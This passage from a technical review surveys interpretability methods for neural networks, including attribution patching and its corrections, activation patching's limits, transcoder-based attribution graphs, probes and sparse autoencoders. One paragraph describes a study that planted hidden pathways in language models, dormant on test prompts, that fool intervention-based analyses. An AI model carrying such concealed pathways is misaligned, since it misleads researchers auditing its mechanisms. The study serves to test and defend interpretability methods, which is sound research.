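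A later version averages the gradient at several points between the clean and corrupted activations, as integrated gradients does for inputs. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) describes it as more reliable than the single-gradient score. However, all activations move together along the path, so each score also includes interactions with other components. Moving one component at a time avoids this and gives the exact patching effect, as long as there are no jumps on the path. Zhang and Wang calculate that this would take 10,240 backward passes per prompt for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B. Patching each head directly takes only 1,024 forward passes, so the exact version saves no computation, though it is useful as a benchmark.

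### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Kramár and colleagues looked for false negatives, which are components that matter but receive a low estimate, and found two causes. False positives are less of a problem because researchers can patch the highest-ranked components directly and discard those with no real effect.

**Saturated attention.** An attention head compares a query vector from one position with key vectors from that position and earlier ones. A function called softmax turns the match scores into weights that add up to 1. When one weight is close to 1, a slight change to a key or query barely alters the weights, so the gradient through the softmax is close to zero. Replacing the key or query entirely can still move the head's attention to another token, but the gradient doesn't capture this effect.

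The fix is to calculate the new attention weights exactly from the patched query or key, and use gradients only for the rest of the network. The estimated effect of the patch is the sum, over all attention weights, of the change in each weight times the derivative of the output with respect to that weight. Doing this for every query and key takes less computation in total than two forward passes.

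**Cancelling effects.** A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers. When these two effects nearly cancel, a small error in estimating one can cause a large relative error in the total. Suppose the direct effect is +10 and the indirect effect is −9.5, so the total is 0.5. If the linear approximation overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 5%, the estimated total is 0.025, which is 20 times too small. In one of the Pythia experiments, two of the neurons that attribution patching ranked most wrongly had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects.

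GradDrop addresses this cancellation by repeating the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averaging the absolute values of the estimates. Blocking a layer that carries part of the indirect effect disrupts the cancellation, so the component no longer scores close to zero. A model with L layers needs L backward passes, which takes noticeably more compute, but the number of passes does not depend on the number of components.

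Attribution patching with both changes is called AtP*. In tests on Pythia models with up to 12 billion weights, the attention fix removed most false negatives among attention components, and GradDrop recovered the most important missed neurons. Cancellation mattered less when the researchers averaged over many prompts, because it tends to depend on the particular prompt. To check for remaining false negatives, they patch random subsets of the low-ranked components and calculate a statistical upper limit on any effect AtP* missed. For whole layers, they suggest ordinary patching, since there are fewer components to test and the changes are larger.

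The evaluation tested only how the gradient approximation ranked components, so a researcher who needs the size of each component's effect still has to run activation patching.

### Curvature in the rest of the network

Zhang and Wang studied the size of the error. The next term of the Taylor expansion is the leading part of what attribution patching leaves out:

- f(a + δ) − f(a) = δ · ∇f(a) + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

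H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of f, and the term ½ δᵀHδ measures how far the output curves away from the straight line. If the activation is a single number, this term equals ½ δ²f″(a).

Zhang and Wang found that most of the curvature comes from the network's response after the patched component, rather than from the component itself (for instance, from a neuron's own activation function). Across three model families, the curvature of the final output was 2 to 66 times as large as the local curvature, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. Correcting the estimates with the local curvature produced errors above 750%, far worse than no correction.

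The correction adds the network-level term. Storing H would take too much memory, but backpropagating through the first backward pass gives the product Hδ directly. For large changes, the method divides the patch into several steps and corrects each one. The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
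|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, IOI | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 |

The five-step correction reduces the error for Llama most on the IOI task, by 82%. On factual recall, it reduces the error by only 8%. With Pythia-410M, a single step doubles the error because the patch is so large that the second-order term overshoots.

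It is harder to say how much compute the correction needs. One step takes two backward passes and five steps take ten. Zhang and Wang count these passes per head and per prompt in their comparisons. By that count, patching the head directly would take less compute and be exact. They also describe a batched calculation that covers all heads in two backward passes, but this joint product includes the interactions between heads, whereas the formula for a single patch includes only the head's own curvature.

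Exact patches can also improve the gradient estimates. The method in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* patches a sample of components, takes the median error of their estimates, and adds it to the estimates for the other components. On Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the error by 17% to 26% compared with spending the same time patching the components with the largest estimates. Errors also recur across prompts, and corrections learned from earlier factual prompts reduced the error in average effects by 75% to 79%. Using the same measured effects without the gradient estimates was 6 to 15 times worse, but it would be the only option left in a network whose gradients are all zero.

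### Relevance patching

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, kept the formula of attribution patching but replaced the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation. Like attribution patching, relevance patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Its modified backward pass treats some input-dependent quantities as constants, so layer normalisation, for example, becomes division by a fixed number. For smooth relatives of the ReLU, such as GELU, the backward pass uses the ratio of output to input instead of the slope.

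The table compares attribution patching and relevance patching with activation patching on 100 pairs of indirect object identification (IOI) prompts. Each cell shows two correlations with the effects measured by activation patching, first for attribution patching and then for relevance patching.

| Model | MLP outputs | Residual stream | Attention outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 → 0.992 | 0.753 → 0.968 | 0.979 → 0.962 |
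| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 → 0.956 | 0.740 → 0.853 | 0.461 → 0.965 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 → 0.952 | 0.391 → 0.769 | 0.942 → 0.956 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 → 0.622 | 0.230 → 0.549 | 0.395 → 0.569 |

The gains are largest for MLP outputs and the residual stream, where Nanda had found the approximation weakest. For Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, relevance patching still reaches a correlation of only 0.55 to 0.62. Even a high correlation doesn't guarantee that the estimated effects are the right size. Relevance patching also requires choosing suitable rules for each architecture, which an ordinary gradient doesn't.

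### A single threshold unit

These networks are all smooth or at least continuous. A threshold unit introduces a jump. Suppose a component's activation a feeds a threshold unit that switches on at 0.7 and whose output has a weight of 5. Patching a from 0.4 to 1.0 switches the unit on and raises the network's output by 5.

We now replace the threshold with a sigmoid, the S-shaped curve σ used earlier, so that f(a) = 5σ(k(a − 0.7)) with steepness k. The slope at the starting point, a = 0.4, is 5kσ(1 − σ), with σ evaluated at k(0.4 − 0.7), and the gradient estimate is 0.6 times this slope. The second-order column adds ½ × 0.6² × f″(0.4) to this estimate.

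| Steepness k | Gradient estimate | With second-order correction | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 1.36 | 5.04 | 4.53 |
| 100 | 0.00000000003 | 0.0000000009 | 5.00 |
| Hard threshold | 0 | 0 | 5 |

At steepness 1 the curve is almost straight and the gradient is accurate. At steepness 10 the gradient estimate is less than a third of the true effect, and the correction recovers most of the difference. At steepness 100 the gradient estimate fails because the starting point lies on a flat stretch where the slope and curvature are both practically zero, so neither indicates the rise ahead. In every row of the table, patching gives the true effect with one forward pass.

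A steep curve can also make the estimate far too large. If a starts at 0.7 and k is 100, the slope is 125. Raising a to 1.0 then has an estimated effect of 37.5 and a true effect of 2.5.

Dividing the patch into steps helps only if the curve rises over some nonzero width. At steepness 100, starting again from 0.4, the five-step correction gives 0.30. Thirty steps give 5.01 but take 60 backward passes, while a single forward pass gives the exact value. Extra steps do not help with the hard threshold, just as extra points on the path did not help integrated gradients. Zhang and Wang assume that the output is twice continuously differentiable along the path of the patch, which is not true of a threshold. The correction can also fail on a ReLU. When z₂ rose from −1 to 1 in the small network, the second derivative at −1 was zero, so the corrected estimate would still be 0 instead of 5.

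Zhang and Wang's reliability score works better than the correction. It divides the size of the second-order term by the size of the gradient estimate, and they suggest distrusting estimates that score above about 0.3. In this example the score is 0.04 at steepness 1, 2.7 at steepness 10 and 30 at steepness 100, so it flags the two bad estimates. At a hard threshold, the score is zero divided by zero. Zhang and Wang treat it as infinite whenever the gradient estimate is zero, which would flag every component behind a threshold, whether or not the component matters.

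The attention fix in AtP* suggests a partial remedy. Recalculating the threshold unit's output for the patched activation shows that the output changes from 0 to 1. Multiplying this change by the derivative after the unit, which is 5, gives the right answer. This works for the first threshold after the patch, but a second one would again reduce the derivative to zero. The same problem arises in language models where a patch can change which expert subnetworks process a token.

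Relevance patching does not solve this problem either. Under its rule for activation functions, the threshold unit's coefficient would be its output divided by its input. Before the patch this is 0/0.4 = 0, so the estimate is zero. For the reverse patch, from 1.0 down to 0.4, the coefficient is 1 and the estimate is a fall of 3, but the true fall is 5.

### The limits of patching itself

Activation patching measures the true effect of an intervention, but that effect may not show how the network normally works. One reason is that patching combines activations from different real runs, which can put the network in a state that no real input produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that this is common across many kinds of intervention.

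Whether an unnatural patched activation does any harm depends on the later layers. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on all the test prompts but could switch on when an intervention pushed the model into an unusual state, so the model could give the expected answer by a route it never normally used. Checking how far the patched activation lay from natural ones did not reliably expose these cases. A better test forced later neurons back into their normal ranges and measured how much of the answer disappeared.

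Using this test, Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8% of successful interventions in the original GPT-2 and Pythia models depended on abnormal activity in individual neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successful interventions on a grammar task did, but only when an optimiser searched for them under restrictions that excluded the most natural solution. The test was less reliable when every neuron stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unusual. This weakness would matter more in a network of threshold units, because a unit that can only output 0 or 1 rarely leaves its normal range.

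Backup components can completely hide a component's effect. In GPT-2 Small, some attention heads normally contribute little but take over when an earlier head fails. Nanda gives the example of head 9 in layer 9, whose removal makes later heads contribute much more. Patching that disables such a head may barely change the output, even though the head was contributing substantially to it. Attribution patching can sometimes identify the head anyway, because its linear estimate does not capture the compensation exactly.

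The effects of patching components separately may not add up to the effect of patching them together. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that the measured effect of one component includes its interactions with others. Suppose the output is 10 when two heads are both active and 0 otherwise. Disabling either head lowers the output by 10, so the separate effects add up to 20, twice the effect of disabling both. These interactions grow with the distance between the clean and corrupted activations. They are negligible when the model is nearly linear between those activations, which is also when the gradient estimate is accurate.

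The choice of output measure can also mislead. In the IOI task, the logit difference has opposite signs in the clean and corrupted runs. A patch that erased both logits would bring the difference to zero, which looks like recovering half of the clean behaviour. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends combining patching with other evidence: disabling the proposed circuit should destroy the behaviour, a simpler replacement should preserve it, and the result should hold for new prompts.

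Circuits often fail the last of these tests. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of prompt sets that posed the same task in different ways, such as with active or passive sentences. The circuit from each set also explained the model's behaviour on the other set in only 43 pairs. Bayat Makou and colleagues found the opposite problem in 75 circuits that they extracted with ACDC from five Pythia models for a copying task. The circuits contained different edges depending on how common the copied words were, and even repeated searches with the same kind of words gave different results. Yet the circuits worked about equally well on all the words, so their differences were not evidence of different mechanisms.

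## Attribution graphs and the replacement model they differentiate

An attribution graph shows how a network responds to one prompt in more detail than activation patching, which can show that a component matters for an answer but not what information it passes on. The graph's nodes are features, which are patterns of activation that usually correspond to something recognisable, such as "Texas" or "say a word that starts with D". Its edges give the direct effect of each feature on later features and on the output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic developed the current method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). The method computes derivatives, but only through a simplified copy of the network in which every step between two features is linear, and it never differentiates the original network's MLPs.

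### Training the transcoders

A transcoder is a sparse network that learns to reproduce a layer's output from its input. Ameisen and colleagues use transcoders to replace MLPs, whose individual neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. A transcoder has many more features than the MLP has neurons, but only a few are active at once, which makes its features easier to interpret.

In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If x is the residual stream entering the MLP at layer ℓ, then:

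- feature activations at layer ℓ: a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ))
- reconstructed MLP output: ŷ(ℓ) = Σₖ W_dec(k→ℓ) a(k), summed over layers k = 1 to ℓ

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise outputs zero. W_enc contains an encoder vector for each feature, which determines what the feature responds to. W_dec contains each feature's decoder vectors, which determine what the feature adds to each layer's output. Training minimises the squared difference between ŷ and the MLP's real output, plus a penalty for having many active features.

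Training the transcoder requires only the original model's activations, which Ameisen and colleagues recorded during forward passes and stored on disk. As with a probe, the training gradients do not run through the original model. The transcoder's JumpReLU is discontinuous at its threshold, so the researchers used a surrogate gradient there.

Training a transcoder takes a lot of computation. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on one H100 processor for a two-billion-weight Gemma 2 model, and 3,844 hours for the nine-billion-weight version. Their largest transcoder, built for the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku, had 30 million features and was trained on about 16 billion tokens.

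### A copy that is exact for one prompt

Substituting the transcoder for all the MLPs gives a replacement model. Its errors build up from layer to layer, so its predictions often differ from the original's. To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns (all the heads' attention weights) and the denominators used in layer normalisation. The copy treats both as constants.
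2. They replace the MLPs with the transcoder's features.
3. At each layer and token position, they add the difference between the MLP's real output and the reconstruction. These error terms are also constants.

The local model's activations and output now match the original model's exactly on this prompt. Because the local model is constructed to match, this is not evidence that the two models would respond to a change in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which is also reliable only near one point.

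### The edge formula

The graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likeliest output tokens. For a source feature s and a target feature t, the edge is:

- A(s→t) = a_s × Σ_ℓ d_s(ℓ)ᵀ J(ℓ→t) e_t

Here a_s is the activation of the source, d_s(ℓ) is its decoder vector for layer ℓ, and e_t is the target's encoder vector. The sum runs from the source's layer to the layer before the target's. J(ℓ→t) is a Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives that describes how a change in the residual stream at layer ℓ affects the residual stream at the target's position and layer. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a separate transcoder for each layer, so its sum has only one term.

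An edge measures the source's contribution to the target's pre-activation, which is the input to the target's JumpReLU. The target's incoming edges, including those from tokens and error terms, add up to this pre-activation.

A backward pass through the original model computes J, treating the MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalisation denominators as constants. One pass gives all the edges into one target. This leaves only additions and multiplications by known numbers, so J is a sum over paths from source to target. At each step of a path, the signal either stays in the residual stream unchanged or passes through an attention head, which multiplies it by a fixed attention weight and matrix.

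For example, suppose a source with activation 4 reaches a target at a later token through two heads. The first head has an attention weight of 0.5, and the product of the decoder vector, the head's matrix and the encoder vector is 0.6. The second has an attention weight of 0.1 and a product of −1. The derivative of the target's pre-activation with respect to the source is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.2, so the edge is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8.

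A researcher could therefore compute the graph without automatic differentiation, by adding a source's decoder vectors to the frozen copy, carrying them forward and multiplying the result by each later encoder vector. This gives the exact edges because the copy is linear between features. A full graph takes a similar number of runs either way, since this method needs one run per source and the backward method needs one per target. But the backward method lets researchers start from the output and trace only the most influential features.

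### Pruning and reading the graph

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the important ones, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge and scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, the influence of every node on every other through all paths is:

- B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Pruning keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. This typically leaves 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges. The calculation needs no derivatives, but because it ignores signs, a node can score highly even if its effects cancel out.

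The graph for the prompt "calc: 36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku contains parallel paths. One computes the last digit with features that respond when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9, and others estimate the size of the sum. Ameisen and colleagues tested this in the original model by reversing the activations of the features for "ends in 6". The model then answered 98 instead of 95, changing only the last digit.

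Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *Circuit-Tracer*, an open-source library for building attribution graphs. *DifFRACT* (2026) extends the method to image generators. Its graphs of the image model FLUX.1[dev] took an average of 46 minutes each on one A100 processor.

### How faithful the graphs are

The most demanding test is to run the replacement model without error terms or frozen attention. Ameisen and colleagues did this for an 18-layer research model, using a transcoder with 10 million features. They excluded easy prompts by choosing tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of these prompts. The transcoder's reconstruction error was about 11.5%, with an average of 88 features active per token. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had an error of 21.7%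 with 235 active features.

Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error terms. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines completeness as the fraction of each node's input that comes from features or tokens instead of error terms, averaged so that influential nodes count more. This is unrelated to the completeness of attribution methods. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt through features. In one representative graph from Ameisen and colleagues, completeness was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61, so 39% of the influence began at error terms. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37.

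Error terms can also hide the whole mechanism. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware in garbled spelling, almost all the nodes at the garbled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. Newer transcoders bring small improvements. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) lets all layers share a budget of 360 active features per token, which raised the replacement score by 0.04 and completeness by 0.008 compared with fixed budgets for each layer.

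These scores describe only the copy. To test the graphs against the original model, Ameisen and colleagues switched off each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured the change in later features. The rank correlation between the influence in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72. This is encouraging, but they froze the attention patterns during the interventions. They also note that these experiments would almost always confirm direct edges, because those effects follow from the same fixed weights. The main test is therefore whether the graphs predict indirect effects correctly.

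They also made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original model and compared how the two responded. One layer later, the responses pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the squared error was about 40% of the size of the response. The differences grew considerably in later layers.

*DifFRACT* reports similar correlations for image generators when researchers remove one feature at a time from the original model, with medians of 0.69 for FLUX.1[schnell], 0.64 for FLUX.1[dev] and 0.57 for Stable Diffusion 3.5. In internal checks, however, the edges failed to account for a median of 43% of a feature's value in Stable Diffusion 3.5, compared with 20% in FLUX.1[dev]. This difference is mostly because the features in Stable Diffusion are weaker, so small gaps are a larger share of their value.

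### Does the graph explain the copy or the original?

A transcoder can produce the right outputs through a different computation from the original model's. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that an attribution graph explains the replacement model first, and explains the original only if the replacement is faithful. It compares the replacement model to a model organism in biology, such as a mouse studied to learn about humans.

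Ameisen and colleagues accept that they cannot guarantee that the transcoder uses the same mechanism as the original model. Even a transcoder with no error on its training data might have learned a function that differs from the model's on unusual inputs. They hope to reduce the risk by training on varied text and by requiring the transcoder to match every layer instead of only the final output. They mainly rely on testing the mechanisms afterwards by intervening on the original model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* grants that this check is partly independent. In one graph, "Texas" features lead to the answer "Austin". When researchers replaced them with California features, the original model answered "Sacramento", which a badly wrong graph would probably not have predicted.

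The reply covers only the mechanisms that researchers have tested, and those tests are coarse. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed whole groups of features at once and chose the layers where the effect was largest. They also describe a case where their own graph may be misleading. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", single-layer transcoders show a chain of Copenhagen features that activate one another over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder merges them into features at layer 1, which simplifies the graph but hides any such chain in the original model.

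*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) provides more direct evidence of a mismatch. The study examined 13 open-source transcoders and identified "neuron features", whose encoder and decoder vectors closely match those of a single neuron. In late layers, these features often account for about half of all feature activations. When the transcoder's derivatives were compared with those of the original MLP, the agreement came mainly from neuron features. The other features did not match the MLP's derivatives and varied more between training runs.

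They also built a replacement model from the original neurons, keeping only the most active ones and training a linear correction to their combined output. Its predictions were closer to the original model's than the transcoders' were, but it reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately. Transcoders were better at detecting narrow concepts. In a test with 1,500 two-word phrases, the example that most strongly activated the best transcoder feature contained the right phrase 75.6% of the time, while for neurons this almost never happened. In their 2026 survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues list "the proxy fidelity problem" as an open problem.

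### Explaining the frozen attention patterns

Freezing attention makes the edges linear, but the graph then cannot explain why a head attended to a particular token. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The graph shows that the answer came from the earlier "Sally", but not how the model found that word, which is the interesting part. For this reason, Ameisen and colleagues describe graphs for some prompts as essentially useless.

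Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain the match scores that a head computes before the softmax. Each score is a product of the vectors at two positions. If each vector is a sum of features, the score splits into contributions from pairs of features:

- contribution of features i and j = aᵢ × aⱼ × (vᵢᵀ W_QK vⱼ)

The a's are activations, the v's are feature vectors, and W_QK is the head's fixed matrix. Computing the contributions takes only multiplication. In the Sally example, the heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features in the relevant heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts.

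This doesn't fully explain the attention pattern, because the softmax makes the attention to each earlier position depend on the scores of all the others. Researchers have to compare the scores at different positions by hand to find out why a head gave little attention to some of them.

Kamath and colleagues also had to work out which heads carried each edge. A transcoder edge can cross many layers, and the number of possible paths through heads grows exponentially with the number of layers crossed. They therefore replaced the transcoders with sparse autoencoders, which describe the residual stream at every layer, and computed gradients between neighbouring layers. Because these gradients pass through the original MLPs, the attributions are no longer linear and may hold only very close to the prompt. If the MLPs used threshold units, the part of each edge that runs through an MLP would be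 zero.

The alternative is to replace attention as well. An update on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes one approach, the multitoken transcoder, though it still takes its attention patterns from the original model. Kamath and colleagues found that multitoken transcoders accumulated larger errors than their sparse autoencoders. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) combined transcoders with a sparse replacement for attention and recovered the mechanism for repeating earlier text in a two-layer transformer. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers graphs of this kind for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model.

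Other researchers simplify the attention itself. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) retrained GPT-2 to use fewer attention connections. Explaining 90% of the attribution then took about 16 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads, but the graphs describe the retrained model. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) instead break down the matching between positions in existing models into a few interpretable components.

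### Copying a system that has no derivatives

These studies all used networks that researchers can train by gradient descent, so we can only infer how the method would work on a network of threshold units. Its construction suggests that much of it would still work, because the edges stop at the pre-activation and never include the unit's slope.

Take the two-input threshold network from earlier, whose gradient at (2, 1) is (0, 0). A graph with the units themselves as nodes still has informative edges:

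| Source | Edge to first unit | Edge to second unit | Edge to output |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2 | 4 | – |
| x₂ | 1 | −3 | – |
| First unit | – | – | 2 |
| Second unit | – | – | 5 |

The edges into the second unit add up to 1, and the unit switches off if that sum falls below 0. Because x₂ has a weight of −3, raising it by more than 1/3 switches the unit off. The pruning calculation doesn't use slopes either, and assigns 60% of the influence to x₁ and 40% to x₂. But these percentages don't predict the effect of an intervention. Setting both inputs to zero leaves the output at 7, so researchers would still need overwriting experiments.

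If the units are hard to interpret, a transcoder could replace a whole block of them. It could also replace a lookup table or a set of decision trees, as long as researchers can record the vectors that enter and leave the block. The transcoder can reproduce a jump exactly. For example, a JumpReLU with a threshold of 1, minus an ordinary ReLU applied to z − 1, equals 1 when z is above 1 and 0 otherwise.

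However, recordings may not determine the edges. Suppose a unit switches on only when two binary inputs are both on. A copy with weights of 1 and 1 and a threshold of 1.5 matches every possible recording, and so does a copy with weights of 1 and 3 and a threshold of 3.5. The two edges are equal in the first copy's graph, but one is three times as large as the other in the second's. More recordings would not show which graph is right, because the inputs never take values between 0 and 1.

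The parts that connect the blocks must be linear, or become linear when researchers hold some recorded values constant. Attention and normalisation meet this condition. So does a switch that sends a signal along one of several routes, because the signal passes through unchanged once the route is fixed. A threshold between blocks does not, because holding its output constant would remove the connection, so it has to become a node or part of a transcoder. Researchers also need to know the connecting weights. For a physical device with unknown wiring, they would have to measure each source's effects by injecting a signal, which takes at least one run per source.

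A transcoder can also reproduce the effect of a discrete choice without explaining the choice. In *Circuit Tracing in Autoregressive Protein Language Models*, Tsui, Deinzer and colleagues (2026) studied ProGen3, a protein model that sends each token to a few of many expert subnetworks. They trained a cross-layer transcoder to reproduce the experts' combined output, including the effect of the routing. When the replacement model generated proteins, it recovered about 60% of the original's likelihood per token. Its predictions of the effects of mutations had an average correlation of 0.28 with experimental results, compared with 0.29 for the original. To limit how much errors built up, the researchers kept the original's attention outputs and, during generation, supplied its real activations from the preceding step.

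Tsui and colleagues acknowledge that this approach "abstracts away the internal routing logic" and suggest learning separate features for each expert. Another option would be to adapt the method of Kamath and colleagues. A router scores each expert before it chooses, and if each score is a weighted sum of the input, it can be split into contributions from features. Comparing the contributions to the scores of the chosen and rejected experts would show which features decided the choice, without a derivative through the choice.

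## Methods that use recorded activations: probes and sparse autoencoders

Probes and sparse autoencoders, like the transcoders behind attribution graphs, learn from recorded activations. Researchers run the network on many inputs, save the activations of one layer, and fit a separate, much smaller model to them. The basic versions of both methods never differentiate the network under study, so they can also work on networks without useful derivatives. Some well-known variants do differentiate it, as do some published comparisons that appear to test activation-only methods.

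### Linear probes and differences of means

Barez and colleagues write that probing research flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers tested whether a classifier could predict syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length from a layer's activations.

The training data are recorded activation vectors h, each with a label y that is 1 if the input has a certain property, such as being in the past tense, and 0 if it does not. A linear probe consists of a weight vector w and a constant b, and training chooses them to minimise the average cross-entropy loss:

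- predicted probability: p = σ(w · h + b)
- loss for one example: −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

The result is a direction, w, and an accuracy on examples not used in training. Researchers usually train probes by gradient descent, but the derivative of the loss with respect to w is (p − y)h, which depends only on the probe's prediction p, the label y and the recorded activation h. Calculating it does not require knowing how the network computed h.

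A simpler method needs no training at all. It subtracts the average activation without the property from the average activation with it:

- w = mean of h over the positive examples − mean of h over the negative examples

Researchers can use either direction to steer a language model's text towards the property. During generation, they replace the activation h with h + αw, where α sets the strength. This overwrites activations but needs no derivatives. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) lists two established methods, ActAdd and CAA, that obtain steering vectors from the difference between activations on contrasting inputs.

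The best direction for detecting a property can differ from the best direction for steering. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, c + n and n, where c is 1 if the property is present and 0 otherwise, and n is an unrelated quantity that varies between inputs. A probe can recover c exactly by subtracting the second number from the first, so its direction is (1, −1). The difference between the mean activations with and without the property approaches (1, 0) with enough examples, because n averages out. Steering along the probe's direction would also lower the second number, which is unrelated to the property.

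### Sparse autoencoders

Probes need labels, so they only find properties that researchers have thought of. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of features from unlabelled recordings. Unlike a transcoder, it reconstructs the same activations that it receives. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give a common form:

- feature activations: z = JumpReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)
- reconstruction: ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec
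- loss: ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (number of active features)

The number λ sets the balance between accurate reconstruction and few active features. As in a transcoder, each feature has an encoder vector, which works like a probe, and a decoder vector, which the feature adds to the reconstruction. Jørgensen and Hansen treat the decoder vector as the better representation of the feature, because an encoder vector may also contain corrections for unrelated signals, like the −1 in the example above.

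As with transcoders, training treats the recorded activation h as a constant, so gradient descent updates only the autoencoder and does not backpropagate through the network under study.

The features come without labels, and *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) describes the usual way to add them. A second language model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a description, then uses the description to predict the feature's activation on other passages. The description therefore depends only on when the feature is active, not on how it affects the output.

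Researchers test a feature's effect by clamping it. They set its activation to a chosen value α, rebuild the activation vector h, and add back the original reconstruction error. This is the same as replacing h with h + (α − z_f)d_f, where z_f is the feature's current activation and d_f is its decoder vector. Clamping is thus a form of steering whose strength depends on how active the feature already is.

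### Variants that differentiate the network

An ordinary autoencoder treats errors in every direction as equally bad, although the network may ignore some directions and depend heavily on others. End-to-end training addresses this by feeding the reconstruction into the rest of the network:

- loss: KL divergence between the network's outputs with h and with ĥ, plus the sparsity penalty

Training the autoencoder on this loss requires a backward pass through all the later layers to compute the derivative of the loss with respect to ĥ. If those layers contain only threshold units, the derivative is zero and the autoencoder learns nothing from the output.

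Researchers can also use gradients to rank the features of an autoencoder trained only on recorded activations. Attribution patching estimates the effect of removing a feature as −z_f(d_f · ∇m), where ∇m is the gradient of an output measure m with respect to h. One backward pass is enough to rank all the features. The gradient is fairly easy to avoid here because removing an inactive feature changes nothing. Researchers can instead remove each active feature in turn, with one forward pass for each, and there are often only tens or hundreds per token.

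Distributed alignment search, or DAS, looks for the directions that represent a particular variable. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, illustrate the idea with addition. The sum 17 + 25 requires carrying a one, but 30 + 47 does not. If a network represents the carry at some layer, copying only that representation from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. With h as the activation for the first sum and h* for the second, DAS searches for k perpendicular unit vectors u₁ to u_k that produce this change:

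- h′ = h + Σⱼ uⱼ (uⱼ · (h* − h)), summed over the k vectors
- loss: cross-entropy between the network's output with h′ and the expected answer

The loss depends on the network's output, so every adjustment to the vectors requires a backward pass through the later layers. On a network of threshold units, the vectors would stay at their random starting values.

Learned masks work in a similar way but select existing units or features instead of learning new directions. Each unit or feature gets a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much of its activation to copy, and training gradually pushes these numbers to 0 or 1. Mueller and colleagues use such masks to select neurons, autoencoder features and principal components (the directions in which recorded activations vary most). Computing the features and components requires only recorded activations, but choosing among them required gradients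 through the network. Repeating the experiment on threshold units would require a search that uses only forward passes.

### Detecting and steering concepts

Gradients through the network add little to detecting a concept, but they often help to change the network's behaviour. The best evidence is *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which compared methods on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in two versions of the language model Gemma 2. For each concept, it used 144 generated training texts, half of which contained the concept, and about 72 generated test texts.

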